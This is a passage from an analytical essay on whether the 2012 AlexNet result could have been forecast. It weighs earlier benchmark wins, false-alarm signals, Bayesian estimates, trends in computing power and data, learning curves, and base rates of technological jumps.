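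A change in what other researchers were doing would have been a better guide to timing than LeCun's confidence, which was not new in 2011. Hinton recalls that in 2007 conference organisers thought two papers on deep learning were too many. In 2011 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held four sessions on neural networks. A post on the blog that later published *Deep Learning 2012* suggested that they were making a comeback, though it admitted that it might be too early to say. This sign was new in 2011, but it was small, came from a neighbouring field and included no error rate.

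Muehlhauser acknowledges that these judgments are hard even when the outcome is known. He guesses that at the time he would have been persuaded by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most substantial early critic of AI optimism, but says he can't be confident of it. Anyone who now feels sure they would have sided with Hinton in 2008 is probably too confident.

### The sceptics' demand for real photographs

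Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at Berkeley, was one of the people Hinton had failed to convince. Less than five years after AlexNet, he recalled telling Hinton that persuading vision researchers would take results on the real-world image collections they used. Malik thought Hinton had taken the advice seriously, and he liked to think the conversation had helped inspire AlexNet.

This is a recollection, but it is unusually credible because Malik was admitting that he had been wrong about neural networks. It was also reasonable to demand more than results on toys photographed in a studio. Vision researchers thought of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's tiny pictures as toy problems, and they had already seen that success on simplified tests could mislead. Parikh and Zitnick (2010) compared people with programs on several collections and found that the programs came close to human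 accuracy on contrived ones such as Caltech-6 but did far worse than people on more realistic ones, including PASCAL.

For years, nobody could have passed Malik's test, because the field's own datasets were too small to train a large network. Poor results on them showed that networks were not yet useful for the field's problems, but gave little indication of how networks would perform with a million labelled photographs. A sceptic could have kept the same standard of proof and still expected networks to do better as datasets grew.

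Other resistance is harder to defend. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that around the time of AlexNet, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky and colleagues were on LeCun's side, and the reviewers might have described their reasons differently. But if the account is fair, no error rate could have satisfied the reviewers, because even a network that learned its own features perfectly would have taught them just as little about design.

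Malik and many of his colleagues were sceptical but open to evidence. He remembers that the audience in Florence was impressed but argued about whether other groups could reproduce the result and whether it would carry over to finding objects within a picture. Both sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories to check. Malik became a co-author of R-CNN, the system that showed the result did carry over to finding objects, and by his account the evidence was clear within a year or two.

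## Were there earlier signs in smaller tests?

An outside forecaster who, like Malik, demanded results on real photographs had little evidence until October 2012, because the networks' earlier successes were on smaller and simpler tests. The table lists the main early successes, all made public before September 2012, in chronological order.

| Public by | Test | Neural network's error | Best rival's error | Rival method |
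|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | TIMIT, speech sounds | 23.0% | 24.4% | several classifiers combined |
| March 2010 | MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.35% | 0.39% | convolutional network |
| April 2011 | Bing voice search, whole queries | 30.4% | 36.2% | GMM-HMM |
| 2011 | German traffic signs | 0.54% | 1.69% | another convolutional network |
| February 2012 | Chinese characters, scanned | 6.5% | 10.01% | hand-designed features |
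| February 2012 | CIFAR-10, tiny photographs | 11.21% | 18.50% | sparse coding |

### Speech sounds and voice queries

In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton trained the 2009 network on sentences from 462 speakers and tested it on 24 others. They measured phone error rate, which works like word error rate but counts individual speech sounds. The network made about 6% fewer errors than the best earlier method.

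Even that small margin depended on the version of the network. Three versions with different final layers practically tied at an error rate of 22.0% on the recordings that the researchers used for tuning. On the test recordings their error rates were 23.0%, 23.4% and 23.7%, and the comparison with other methods uses the 23.0%. That comparison also includes an older recurrent neural network, which feeds its earlier outputs back in as inputs. Its error rate was 26.1%, compared with 27.3% for a standard HMM system. So a neural network had already done well on TIMIT without displacing the Gaussian mixtures.

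A year later, in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues (2010) reduced the error to 20.5% with a different first stage and reported that no published system had done better. Their error was about four percentage points, or 16%, lower than that of the best rival in the 2009 comparison. A lucky choice of version might explain a gain of one point, but it is unlikely to explain one this large.

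Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) then tried a deep network on spoken queries to Bing's mobile search. It reduced error by 16%. This understates the gain, because 6% of the queries contained a word outside the recogniser's vocabulary, so no system could have got them entirely right. On the remaining queries, the network removed 19% of the errors.

The journal version, *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2012), appeared online in April 2011 and in print in January 2012. It shows how much different changes contributed to the gain. The team's first networks learned to recognise states of whole speech sounds, as most networks of the 1990s had. Switching to the GMM-HMM's 761 finer states, which also depend on the neighbouring sounds, raised accuracy on the tuning queries from 59.3% to 68.1%. Going from one hidden layer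 to five added only another 2.2 points.

With the finer states, even a network with a single hidden layer beat the Gaussian mixtures on the voice-search task. On Switchboard the single-layer network lost to them, and most of the gain came from depth. A forecaster who had studied the voice-search paper closely would have correctly expected deep networks to win on Switchboard, but would probably have underestimated how much depth mattered.

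### Digits, traffic signs and Chinese characters

Most of the early image results came from IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Schmidhuber's group worked. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their best network misread 35 test digits, compared with 39 for the previous record-holder. They call the difference significant, but with so few errors, chance could easily produce a gap of four digits.

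Neural networks had also produced the two best earlier results on MNIST, in 2003 and 2006, so the new record was almost no evidence about whether networks would overtake support vector machines. It was better evidence about training, because a network with about 12 million weights, no convolutional layers and no pre-training had learned successfully from random weights by ordinary methods. The group had used a graphics card and an endless supply of slightly distorted digits.

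The German traffic-sign contest of 2011 was a better test of neural networks against other methods. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, who organised it, report in *Man vs. Computer* (2012) that the first stage attracted more than 20 teams using support vector machines, random forests (votes among many decision trees) and several kinds of neural network. The final data set has 51,840 pictures of 43 kinds of sign, cut from about ten hours of video filmed from a car.

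The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*, from January 2011, lists IDSIA first with 98.98% and LeCun and Pierre Sermanet second with 98.97%. Both teams used convolutional networks. The benchmark's results for the final give IDSIA 99.46%, Sermanet and LeCun 98.31%, and the random forests 96.14%, which means the random forests made about seven times as many mistakes as IDSIA. Two separate groups had now beaten the other methods with convolutional networks, so it was less likely that the result depended on one laboratory's skill.

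The winning program also beat people, who averaged 98.84%. The organisers got that figure by dividing the test pictures among 32 volunteers, about 400 each, and asking them to click on the matching sign. It is a fair measure of how well ordinary people do a dull task. But signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, and the organisers had already cropped each picture to the sign, so the contest did not show whether a network could find and recognise objects in a cluttered photograph.

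The Chinese-character contest is less well known but probably more relevant to ImageNet. Zhang, Bengio and Liu (2016) report that every system in the 2010 contest used traditional methods, and that an IDSIA convolutional network won the scanned-character task in 2011. *ICDAR 2011 Chinese handwriting recognition competition* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2011) reports that eight groups submitted 25 systems across four tasks, and that the best score on scanned characters was 92.18%. The organizers tested the systems on characters they had not released, so no team could have tuned its program to the test.

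The error rates in the table come from a public collection of the same kind. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber later tested their network on it in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012). The network had to distinguish 3,755 characters, with 240 training examples of each. The task had more categories than ImageNet and fewer examples of each, so it was further from LeCun's condition of few categories and many examples, but the network still won. A forecaster could have stopped treating many categories and few examples as a reason for doubt, although a centred character on a blank background is far simpler than a photograph.

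The CIFAR-10 result in the same paper seems closest to ImageNet, because its images are colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The 11.21% error came from averaging the outputs of eight networks. Individually, the networks had an average error of 17.42%, only about one point better than the sparse-coding system. Most of the gain therefore came from combining networks, and a forecaster comparing single systems would have seen a modest lead.

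### Speech as evidence about images

By the end of 2011, a deep network had also made a third fewer errors than a matched GMM-HMM on Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone conversations. A forecaster interested in ImageNet had to decide how much this speech result should count as evidence about image recognition.

Like image recognition, speech recognition had long relied on hand-designed measurements. People often replied to Hinton and LeCun that neural networks did well only on problems nobody had worked on very hard. The Switchboard result was a serious counterexample, because speech recognition was a mature field with strong systems.

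The gains had also grown as the tasks got harder, from 6% on TIMIT to 16% on voice search and 33% on Switchboard. If the method had been suited only to small problems, one would expect the opposite. (The smaller gains on broadcast news and YouTube spoil this pattern, but Hinton and colleagues did not publish their table until November 2012.)

Theory also linked the two fields, since Dahl and colleagues had chosen deep networks for speech partly because of the argument for depth that Bengio and LeCun had made about vision. Their voice-search paper suggests that hard problems in both vision and hearing involve a few underlying causes that combine in many ways, which a shallow method can represent only very inefficiently. They admit that they could not show this was why their system worked. Still, if the argument was right about one field, it was more likely to be right about the other.

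The speech results may not have been a good basis for predicting success in image recognition, because only a small part of the speech recogniser had changed, whereas an image network would have to do the whole job. The speech networks were also not convolutional, and they relied on pre-training.

The amount of training data is a harder problem. A speech recogniser labels 100 windows of sound per second, so the 24 hours of voice queries contained about 8.6 million labelled windows, or roughly 11,000 for each of 761 states. ImageNet had 1,200 photographs per category. Each speech example had 429 numbers (11 windows with 39 measurements each), while even a moderately sized colour photograph has more than 100,000. The image network would have to learn from far more complicated inputs with about a tenth as many examples of each category. Neighbouring windows of sound are nearly identical, so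 these figures overstate speech's advantage in data, but a vision researcher in 2011 could reasonably have made this objection.

The speech results were therefore good evidence that deep networks could beat well-engineered systems, but weaker evidence that they would do so on photographs. Someone who mostly doubted deep networks in general should have changed their mind a good deal, while someone worried about the shortage of labelled photographs should have changed it only slightly.

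Another speech result just missed the cutoff. *Application Of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks To Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly and Nguyen, 2012) reported Google's tests at a conference in September 2012, a few weeks before AlexNet.

### Signs that led nowhere

A list of early signs is misleading if it includes only those that came true. Neural networks had looked promising for speech recognition once before. According to Dahl and colleagues, researchers began combining them with HMMs around 1990, and by the mid-1990s many considered the combination promising for large-vocabulary recognition. Some of these systems beat Gaussian mixtures, but only slightly.

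The work then stalled, as researchers struggled to train networks well with more than two hidden layers. Gaussian mixtures were much easier to train across many computers and easier to adapt to a new speaker. Researchers also kept improving the GMM-HMM in ways that networks could not use. Around 1999, many researchers gave up on replacing Gaussian mixtures and instead used networks to supply them with extra inputs, as the SRI system did.

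This account comes from people whose own system had just succeeded, and the faults they find in the old networks are mostly the ones they had fixed. But the outcome isn't in dispute. A forecaster in 1995 who took the early results as a sign that neural networks would soon take over would have been about fifteen years too early.

The size of the gains would have helped someone tell the two episodes apart before knowing how they ended. In the 1990s the gains were small and mostly on modest vocabularies, whereas by 2011 they were large and had grown as the tasks got larger. But this test would have failed in 2009, when the gain on TIMIT was as unimpressive as those of the 1990s.

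In image recognition, too, records on small tests were sometimes poor predictors of success on larger ones. Convolutional networks set records on MNIST in 2003 and 2006, but neither result led to success on large collections of photographs for years. In 2011 Adam Coates and Andrew Ng set records on CIFAR-10 and on the NORB toy photographs with sparse coding, which describes each patch of an image as a mixture of a few learned patterns. Its error rates were 18.50% and 5.00%, compared with 19.51% and 5.60% for the best convolutional networks. For several months before February 2012, the best result on CIFAR-10, the most similar of these tests to ImageNet, came from sparse coding rather than a deep network. Sparse coding did not win the 2012 ImageNet challenge.

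A rough tally could count an early sign as correct if the same kind of method wins a major test in the same field within two years.

| Sign | Major win within two years? |
|---|---|
| Speech networks of the early 1990s | No |
| MNIST record, 2003 | No |
| MNIST record, 2006 | No |
| TIMIT, 2009 | Yes, on Switchboard in 2011 |
| MNIST record, March 2010 | No, AlexNet came 31 months later |
| Sparse coding on CIFAR-10 and NORB, 2011 | No |
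| Traffic signs, 2011 | Yes, AlexNet |
| Chinese characters, 2011 | Yes, AlexNet |
| CIFAR-10, February 2012 | Yes, AlexNet |

Four of the nine signs were correct, but that is not a usable base rate. Three of those four came from one research group and preceded the same breakthrough. The false alarms are surely undercounted, because most of these cases come from papers by people whose methods won and who had little reason to mention records that led nowhere. A proper count would start with every method that set a record on a small benchmark in, say, 2000 to 2010 and track how each one did later. The contest reports and papers used for this tally do not contain such a count.

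### How far should the 2011 contests have moved a forecaster?

Bayes' rule shows how much the missing count matters. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2011 wants the probability of W, the event that by the end of 2013 a neural network wins the ImageNet challenge and cuts the previous winner's top-5 error by at least a quarter. The evidence, E, is the news that convolutional networks came first in both the traffic-sign contest and the scanned Chinese-character task. All the inputs below are illustrative, since nobody measured them.

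- The prior, P(W), is 5%. This is the forecaster's probability before hearing about the 2011 contests, and it is close to what someone would get by believing in LeCun's claim while having no idea of the date.
- P(E | W) is 60%. If networks were about to win on photographs, they would probably have won easier image contests first, but they might not have entered or might have lost narrowly.
- P(E | not W) is 15%. Networks could also win these contests without being ready for photographs, as they had on handwritten digits.

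The posterior, the probability after taking the news into account, is

P(W | E) = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95) = 0.030 / 0.1725 ≈ 17%

Taking the contests into account more than triples the probability. The two likelihoods affect the result only through their ratio, which here is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. The next table shows the posterior for other priors and ratios.

| Prior | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 10 |
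|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 8% | 17% |
| 5% | 7% | 17% | 34% |
| 15% | 21% | 41% | 64% |

The ratio depends mostly on how often networks win small contests when no breakthrough is coming, which a proper count of false alarms would show. If that happened 40% of the time instead of 15%, the ratio would be 1.5 and a 5% prior would barely change. If it happened 6% of the time, the same prior would rise to 34%. Two reasonable people could have read the same contest results in 2011 and made very different forecasts, and neither had the data to determine which forecast was better justified.

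The example treats the two contests as one piece of evidence because the same group won both with similar programs. Giving each contest its own ratio of 4 would count that evidence twice and produce an estimate of 46%. The Switchboard result came from different people working on a different problem, so there is more reason to give it a separate ratio. That ratio should be small, though, because of the doubts about whether the result carries over to photographs. A ratio of 2 would raise the estimate from 17% to about 30%.

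A weakness of these inputs is that they were chosen with hindsight. A sceptic in 2011 might well have picked a prior of 2% and a ratio of 1.5. Even the more generous figures give W a probability of only 30%, and W covers two contests. If the forecaster split that 30% evenly between them, the chance of a win like AlexNet's in October 2012 would be about 15%.

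## Could growth in computing power and data have predicted it?

A forecaster could have looked at what neural networks needed instead of extrapolating test scores. Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old by 2012, and their supporters had long thought they lacked only faster computers and more labelled examples. If computing power and data were growing at known rates, a forecaster could estimate when a large network would become practical and predict a breakthrough around then. The hard part would be knowing how much computing power and data were enough.

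### Cheaper computing

Cireşan and colleagues, who set the handwritten-digit record in March 2010, wrote that the computing power a euro could buy had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. That is a doubling every 12 to 18 months. They came close to forecasting AlexNet, though without a date, when they suggested that this progress might matter more than better algorithms and that their approach held great promise for many other visual tasks.

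Graphics cards brought a sudden increase in computing power on top of the existing trend. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do much faster than ordinary processors. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, recounts that Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung used a graphics card to run a neural network nearly 20 times faster in 2004, and that Rajat Raina and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 72.6 times in 2008. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, give lower figures, 5 to 15 times at first and more than 35 times by 2012. Such figures can differ because the speed-up depends on the algorithm, the card and how well the program for the ordinary processor is written.

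At Cireşan's rates, a 20-fold speed-up equals four to seven years of ordinary progress, and a 72.6-fold speed-up equals six to nine. Someone who extrapolated processor speed alone would have expected large networks several years too late. The early speed-ups were hard to use because, until 2007, a programmer had to express the network as a series of drawing operations. That year the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its cards in something like ordinary C.

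Two training runs show how much faster hardware had become. *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes a speech network that needed about 10¹⁵ weight updates, which took 21 days on special-purpose hardware. Cireşan's group made up to 5 billion updates per second on one gaming graphics card. At that peak rate, 10¹⁵ updates would take a little over two days.

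### When could a university have trained AlexNet?

The layer sizes that Krizhevsky and colleagues published allow a rough count of the arithmetic AlexNet needed. Each filter in the second layer has 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 weights. The network applies 256 such filters at 27 × 27 positions, which takes about 224 million multiplications. The same calculation for all eight layers gives about 720 million multiplications per photograph, and as many additions.

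Training also requires working backwards through the network, which roughly triples the work, to about 4.3 billion operations per photograph. Assuming about 90 passes through the 1.2 million training photographs, the total is

4.3 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

The run took five to six days on two cards, so each card did about half a trillion operations a second.

Most university groups can afford two gaming graphics cards, so the date depends mainly on how long a group would be willing to wait. The next table shows estimates worked backwards from the 2012 run at Cireşan's two rates, assuming the same spending on hardware.

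| Longest acceptable run | Computing per euro grows 100-fold a decade | Computing per euro grows 1,000-fold a decade |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2009 | 2010 |
| Three months | 2006 | 2008 |
| One year | 2003 | 2006 |

The earlier dates are too optimistic because they ignore memory limits and the difficulty of programming graphics cards before CUDA. AlexNet was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so the Toronto group split it across two. The group also used a simple function in each unit that made training several times faster than the usual one did, and they wrote that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks without it.

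Designing a network also takes more than one training run. Twenty runs of AlexNet would have taken about 110 days in 2012, but between 14 and 29 months on equally expensive hardware in 2009. A university group could probably have trained AlexNet once in 2009 or 2010 if it had already had the design, but developing that design would have been very slow until about 2011.

A somewhat smaller run would also have been enough. The Toronto group trained a version with half as many filters in each convolutional layer on one card, which took slightly longer. Its top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points higher, or about 18.2% on the 2010 test, still ten points lower than that year's winner. Halving the hardware makes the dates in the table another 12 to 18 months earlier.

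### More labelled photographs

The supply of labelled photographs grew unevenly. Researchers using Caltech-101, a collection from 2004, trained on about 3,000 pictures at most. The whole PASCAL VOC collection of 2010 had about 20,000. At that pace, collections would have reached the ImageNet challenge's 1.2 million training photographs in about 2023. The comparison is crude, because the PASCAL figure includes test pictures, but no reasonable extrapolation from the earlier collections reaches ImageNet's size in 2009.

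ImageNet existed because Li decided to build it and Mechanical Turk made the labelling affordable. A forecaster in 2007 would have had to predict that decision, but by 2010 the dataset was available to download. The full collection grew to more than 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories.

Speech recognition had enough data years before the deep-learning breakthrough. IBM was already training on 2,100 hours of telephone conversation in 2004, while the deep network of 2011 used only 309 hours. A forecaster who thought a shortage of transcribed speech was holding neural networks back would have expected them to succeed earlier than they did.

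By the end of 2010, an outsider could have known that the computing power and data for a large image network were available, which would have helped her predict when networks would win. If she was 90% confident that they would win within thirty years, and thought each year equally likely, she would have given them only a 9% chance in any three-year period. If she instead spread the 90% over the ten years from 2010, because she judged that networks had become practical then, she would have put the chance of a win by the end of 2012 at 27%. But she would still have needed a reason to be 90% confident that networks would win.

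### From inputs to error

Someone who correctly predicted the growth in computing power could still have misjudged how much neural networks needed, as Dean did in 1990. As a student that year, he was convinced that they just needed more computing power, and he wrote his thesis on training them with 64 processors instead of one. He now thinks they needed about a million times the computing power of 1990. At Cireşan's rates, a 64-fold increase would have arrived between 1996 and 1999, and a million-fold increase between 2010 and 2020, or somewhat earlier with graphics cards. Dean was right that networks needed more computing power, but a forecast based on a 64-fold increase would have been more than a decade too early.

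What he needed was a learning curve, which shows how a method's error falls as its training set grows. In 1993 Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, published a way to extrapolate one. They worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where training a network on a full database could take weeks, and wanted to know beforehand whether it would be worth the time. For a training set of *l* examples, they modelled the two errors as

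test error = a + b / l^α

training error = a − b / l^α

Here a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, b sets the size of the gap, and α sets how quickly the gap closes. Adding the two errors gives 2a, and subtracting them gives 2b / l^α, which plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. One trains on a few small sets, fits the two lines and uses them to estimate the error for the full set.

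They tested this on a modified version of LeNet, a convolutional network for reading digits. Using three training sets much smaller than the full set of 60,000 digits, they predicted that the modified network would make less than half as many errors as the original. They then spent three weeks training it on the full set, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

The paper also contains a warning that applies directly to 2012. In one illustration, the classifier that does best with 10,000 examples is no longer the best choice once there are more than 15,000. As a made-up example of how large the reversal can be, suppose that with l training examples a hand-designed system has an error of 20 + 500/√l per cent and a network has an error of 5 + 5,000/√l per cent.

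| Training examples | Hand-designed system | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 55.0% |
| 90,000 | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.5% | 10.0% |

To predict that the network would overtake the other system, one must measure how the network's performance changes with more data while it is still the worse of the two. Testing both with 10,000 examples would lead someone to dismiss the network, and extrapolating only the better system's curve would lead them to conclude that a million examples were hardly worth collecting.

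By 2010 a group could have done this for photographs by training a convolutional network on several small fractions of ImageNet and extrapolating the curve of error against training-set size. The forecast would have been imperfect, because the method assumes a fixed network, while a larger training set makes a larger network worthwhile. But it would have taken much less computation than training on the full dataset, and it would have tested the key claim that more data would improve accuracy. Nobody seems to have published such a curve before October 2012.

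### The speech curves

In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan trained speech-recognition networks of various sizes on different amounts of broadcast news to measure how size, data and training time affected the error. Robinson and colleagues describe a grid of sixteen networks with 500 to 4,000 hidden units, trained on about 9 to 74 hours of speech. The error kept falling across the whole range as long as the network and the training set grew together.

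For this reason, they doubled the network to 8,000 units and trained it on 142 hours of speech. Combined with a second recogniser, the larger network had a word error rate of 25.4%, compared with 27.2% for the 4,000-unit network. Some of the gain came from better labels for the training speech, but the forecast based on computing power and data was right.

The gains from more data and larger networks still gave no reason to expect networks to overtake Gaussian mixtures, because conventional recognisers were improving at about the same rate. In the broadcast-news results that Moore collected in 2003, one recogniser's error fell from 19.1% with 67 hours of training speech to 18.0% with 123 hours, a relative reduction of about 6% for slightly less than twice the data. Robinson's group got a reduction of about 7% with roughly twice the data and a network twice as large. The test recordings differed,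 so the two reductions are only roughly comparable.

The networks in these experiments also differed from those of 2011 in two ways. They had only one hidden layer, so the researchers were measuring the benefit of widening that layer, while most of the later improvement on Switchboard came from adding more layers. They also estimated whole speech sounds rather than the finer states that helped so much on voice search. Extrapolating from the results would therefore have predicted only how larger versions of the 1999 networks would perform.

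Moore's estimate that near-zero error would need at least 600,000 hours of speech also depends on his use of straight lines, which must eventually reach zero. The results for the recogniser above bend noticeably:

- 1 hour: 33.3%
- 33 hours: 20.7%
- 67 hours: 19.1%
- 123 hours: 18.0%

The formula from Cortes and colleagues fits these four points to within 0.1 percentage points, with a = 10%, b = 23.3% and α = 0.22. On that curve, the error would be about 11% with a million hours of speech and would never fall below 10%. Four points are too few to determine three parameters precisely, and an error floor of 8% or 12% fits almost as closely. Still, the data suggest that Moore was, if anything, too optimistic about the recognisers of his day.

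Neither version sets a limit on speech recognition in general, because the floor applies only to the method that produced the data points. By 2016, Microsoft had reached a word error rate of 5.8% on telephone conversations, a harder kind of speech to recognize.

### Why the older methods stopped improving first

Thompson and colleagues explain the pattern with a simulation. They set up a prediction problem with 1,000 possible clues, of which only 10 matter, and compared several ways of finding them. An "expert" model uses 10 clues chosen in advance, 9 of them correct. It learns quickly from a few examples, but its accuracy then levels off because it lacks the remaining relevant clue. A flexible model, which is given all 1,000 clues, predicts poorly from a few examples but overtakes the expert model once it has enough of them.

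How soon the flexible model overtakes depends on regularisation, which means discouraging the model from relying on too many clues. The flexible model needed 1,500 examples without regularisation, and 175 with it, to match a model given 15 examples and exactly the right 10 clues. Regularisation reduced the computing needed far less than it reduced the data needed.

SIFT features resemble the expert model, and AlexNet resembles the flexible one. With 60 million weights and only 1.2 million labelled photographs, AlexNet could easily have memorised its training set. The Toronto group prevented this by training on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph and by randomly switching off half the units in two layers, a technique called dropout. They reported that the network overfitted substantially if either measure was removed.

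The analogy is limited because real features aren't a list of ten clues. The simulation also dates from 2020, but a forecaster in 2010 could have drawn the same conclusion from the crossing curves of 1993 or LeCun's 2008 slides.

### The case against more computing, in 2010

The opposite view appealed to many people at the time. In May 2010 a blogger at the economics site EconLog (2010) discussed Fortner's claim that speech recognition had stalled and concluded that "Raw computer power is not enough to solve complex problems." One reader, Mark Bahner, objected that Fortner had picked a curve that ended in 2002. He was also convinced that a computer with far more memory and a faster processor would recognise speech much better, even running the same software.

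Bahner was probably wrong about that. A trained recogniser running on a faster computer produces much the same transcript sooner, unless the recogniser uses the spare time to search through more possible sentences. Extra computing power helps mostly when someone uses it to train a larger model.

The EconLog argument held best for the methods then in use, Gaussian mixtures and hand-designed image features. Even these still improved with extra training data, so "not enough" is more accurate than "no help".

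For neural networks, published evidence already suggested that more computing power could reduce errors. Cireşan and colleagues had shown two months earlier that a network with 1.3 million weights misread 0.49% of the test digits after 23 hours of training, while one with 12 million misread 0.35% after 115 hours. More weights did not always help, as a network with nine narrower layers and 8.9 million weights misread 0.44%. But anyone asking whether computing power still mattered had a reason to consider which method would use it.

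Later work on speech supports this reading. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014), a large study of network design, found that modern deep networks were quite similar to the neural networks speech researchers had used for years. The main differences were more computing power, more training data and better ways of adjusting the weights.

### How much of the 2012 gain came from inputs?

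Data and computing power did not change much between the 2011 and 2012 ImageNet contests. The organisers supplied about the same number of photographs, and at Cireşan's rates computing became 1.6 to 2 times cheaper. The other teams in 2012 had the same photographs and could have bought the same graphics cards, but the best of them had an error rate of 26.2%. Growth in data and computing power that year therefore explains very little of the fall in error from 25.8% to 16.4%. Growth over the previous decade made AlexNet possible, but earlier scores did not reflect it because no leading team had used a method that could take advantage of it.

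Thompson and colleagues offer one way to estimate how much growth that was. Comparing deep-learning models tested on ImageNet, they found that error falls roughly as computing to the power −0.11. Reducing the error from 25.8% to 16.4% along that curve would take

(25.8 / 16.4)^(1/0.11) ≈ 60 times as much computing

That is six to nine years of falling prices at Cireşan's rates, or about one good graphics-card speed-up. The figure is only suggestive, because the uncertainty in the exponent means it could be anywhere from about 24 to 540 times. The curve also describes networks from AlexNet onwards, whereas the 2011 winner was a support vector machine.

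In the same data, computing explains 43% of the variation in performance between models. The date explains another 12%, and by that estimate three years of better methods improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in computing. Nearly half the variation remains unexplained, even though the models are all networks of the same broad family and the estimate was made after their results were known. A forecaster in 2011, who had no such curve, could not have expected to predict performance more accurately.

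Over longer periods, inputs do better. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model AI progress with a formula that economists use for factories:

output = A × (computing)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

A is a constant that sets the scale. They took the exponents from the share of research companies' income that goes to wages, not from the AI data. Doubling the computing raises output by 15%, and doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%. If computing doubles every two years, its contribution doubles every ten years, about as fast as AI papers and patents have grown. The formula fits five decades reasonably well, including the periods when funding for AI collapsed.

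But the formula is unsuitable for predicting a jump, because computing power and the number of researchers change gradually, and so does the output it predicts. It also doesn't account for a field switching from one method to another. The pair's combined index of benchmark scores grew faster than the formula predicts, doubling every two and a half to three years. They suspect this is because AI was taking a growing share of the world's computing power, which their data could not show.

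That growing share also made input-based forecasts less reliable after 2012. Krizhevsky and colleagues predicted in their introduction that their results would improve if one simply waited for faster graphics cards and larger image datasets, but other researchers also used more hardware and trained for longer. A study that Douglas and Verstyuk cite found that the computing used to train leading models doubled about every 18 months until 2010, in line with falling prices, and about every 6 months from then until 2022. Thompson and colleagues give examples that used two graphics cards for under a week in 2012, eight cards for more than ten days in 2017, and about a thousand of Google's specialised chips for six days in 2019. Someone who had correctly extrapolated the price of computing would still have badly underestimated how much of it people would buy once networks started winning.

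## How often do performance trends jump?

Computing power and data grow gradually, so extrapolating them gives little warning that a field is about to switch methods. A forecaster who can't predict a particular switch can still ask how often performance jumps in general. This base rate depends heavily on which cases the forecaster counts.

### Jumps across technologies

The largest count of jumps comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including building heights, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the temperatures at which materials lose their electrical resistance. For each new data point, it calculated how many years of progress the point represented at the previous rate.

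| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

The researchers called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend regular enough that the new point was well outside any plausible continuation. More than three-quarters of the jumps failed this test. For example, the count of books produced in Western Europe has one data point every fifty or hundred years, so it is not very surprising if such a series is sometimes a century ahead of a fitted curve.

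Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were jumps of this kind, but they accounted for about 14% of all progress.

These rates are probably too high for an ordinary trend. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain large jumps, partly by asking the public for suggestions and offering a bounty. The group therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound. It studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps in them, but that seems a smaller problem than the way it chose the trends.

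Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and judged that 12, or 24%, had a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of those would hold up under stricter investigation, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%. The comparable figure from AI Impacts is 12 trends in 38, or 32%. Sempere's sample is fairer, but he relied mostly on encyclopedia entries and his own judgment, so his individual classifications are less reliable.

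His list also mixes broad fields, such as robotics, with narrow products, such as condoms. An AI Impacts researcher pointed out in reply that a broad field contains many separate trends, so there are many chances for a jump. A forecast for a single benchmark should therefore use a lower rate than a forecast of a jump anywhere in AI.

### Which measures jump most

AI Impacts also sorted its trends by what they measured. A "feature" is good to have but isn't the main purpose of the work, while "performance" is close to that purpose.

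| Type of measure | Example | Trends | Jumps of 10+ years per trend | Trends with a 100-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | size of the largest ship | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical feature | brightest artificial light | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | deaths from syphilis | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

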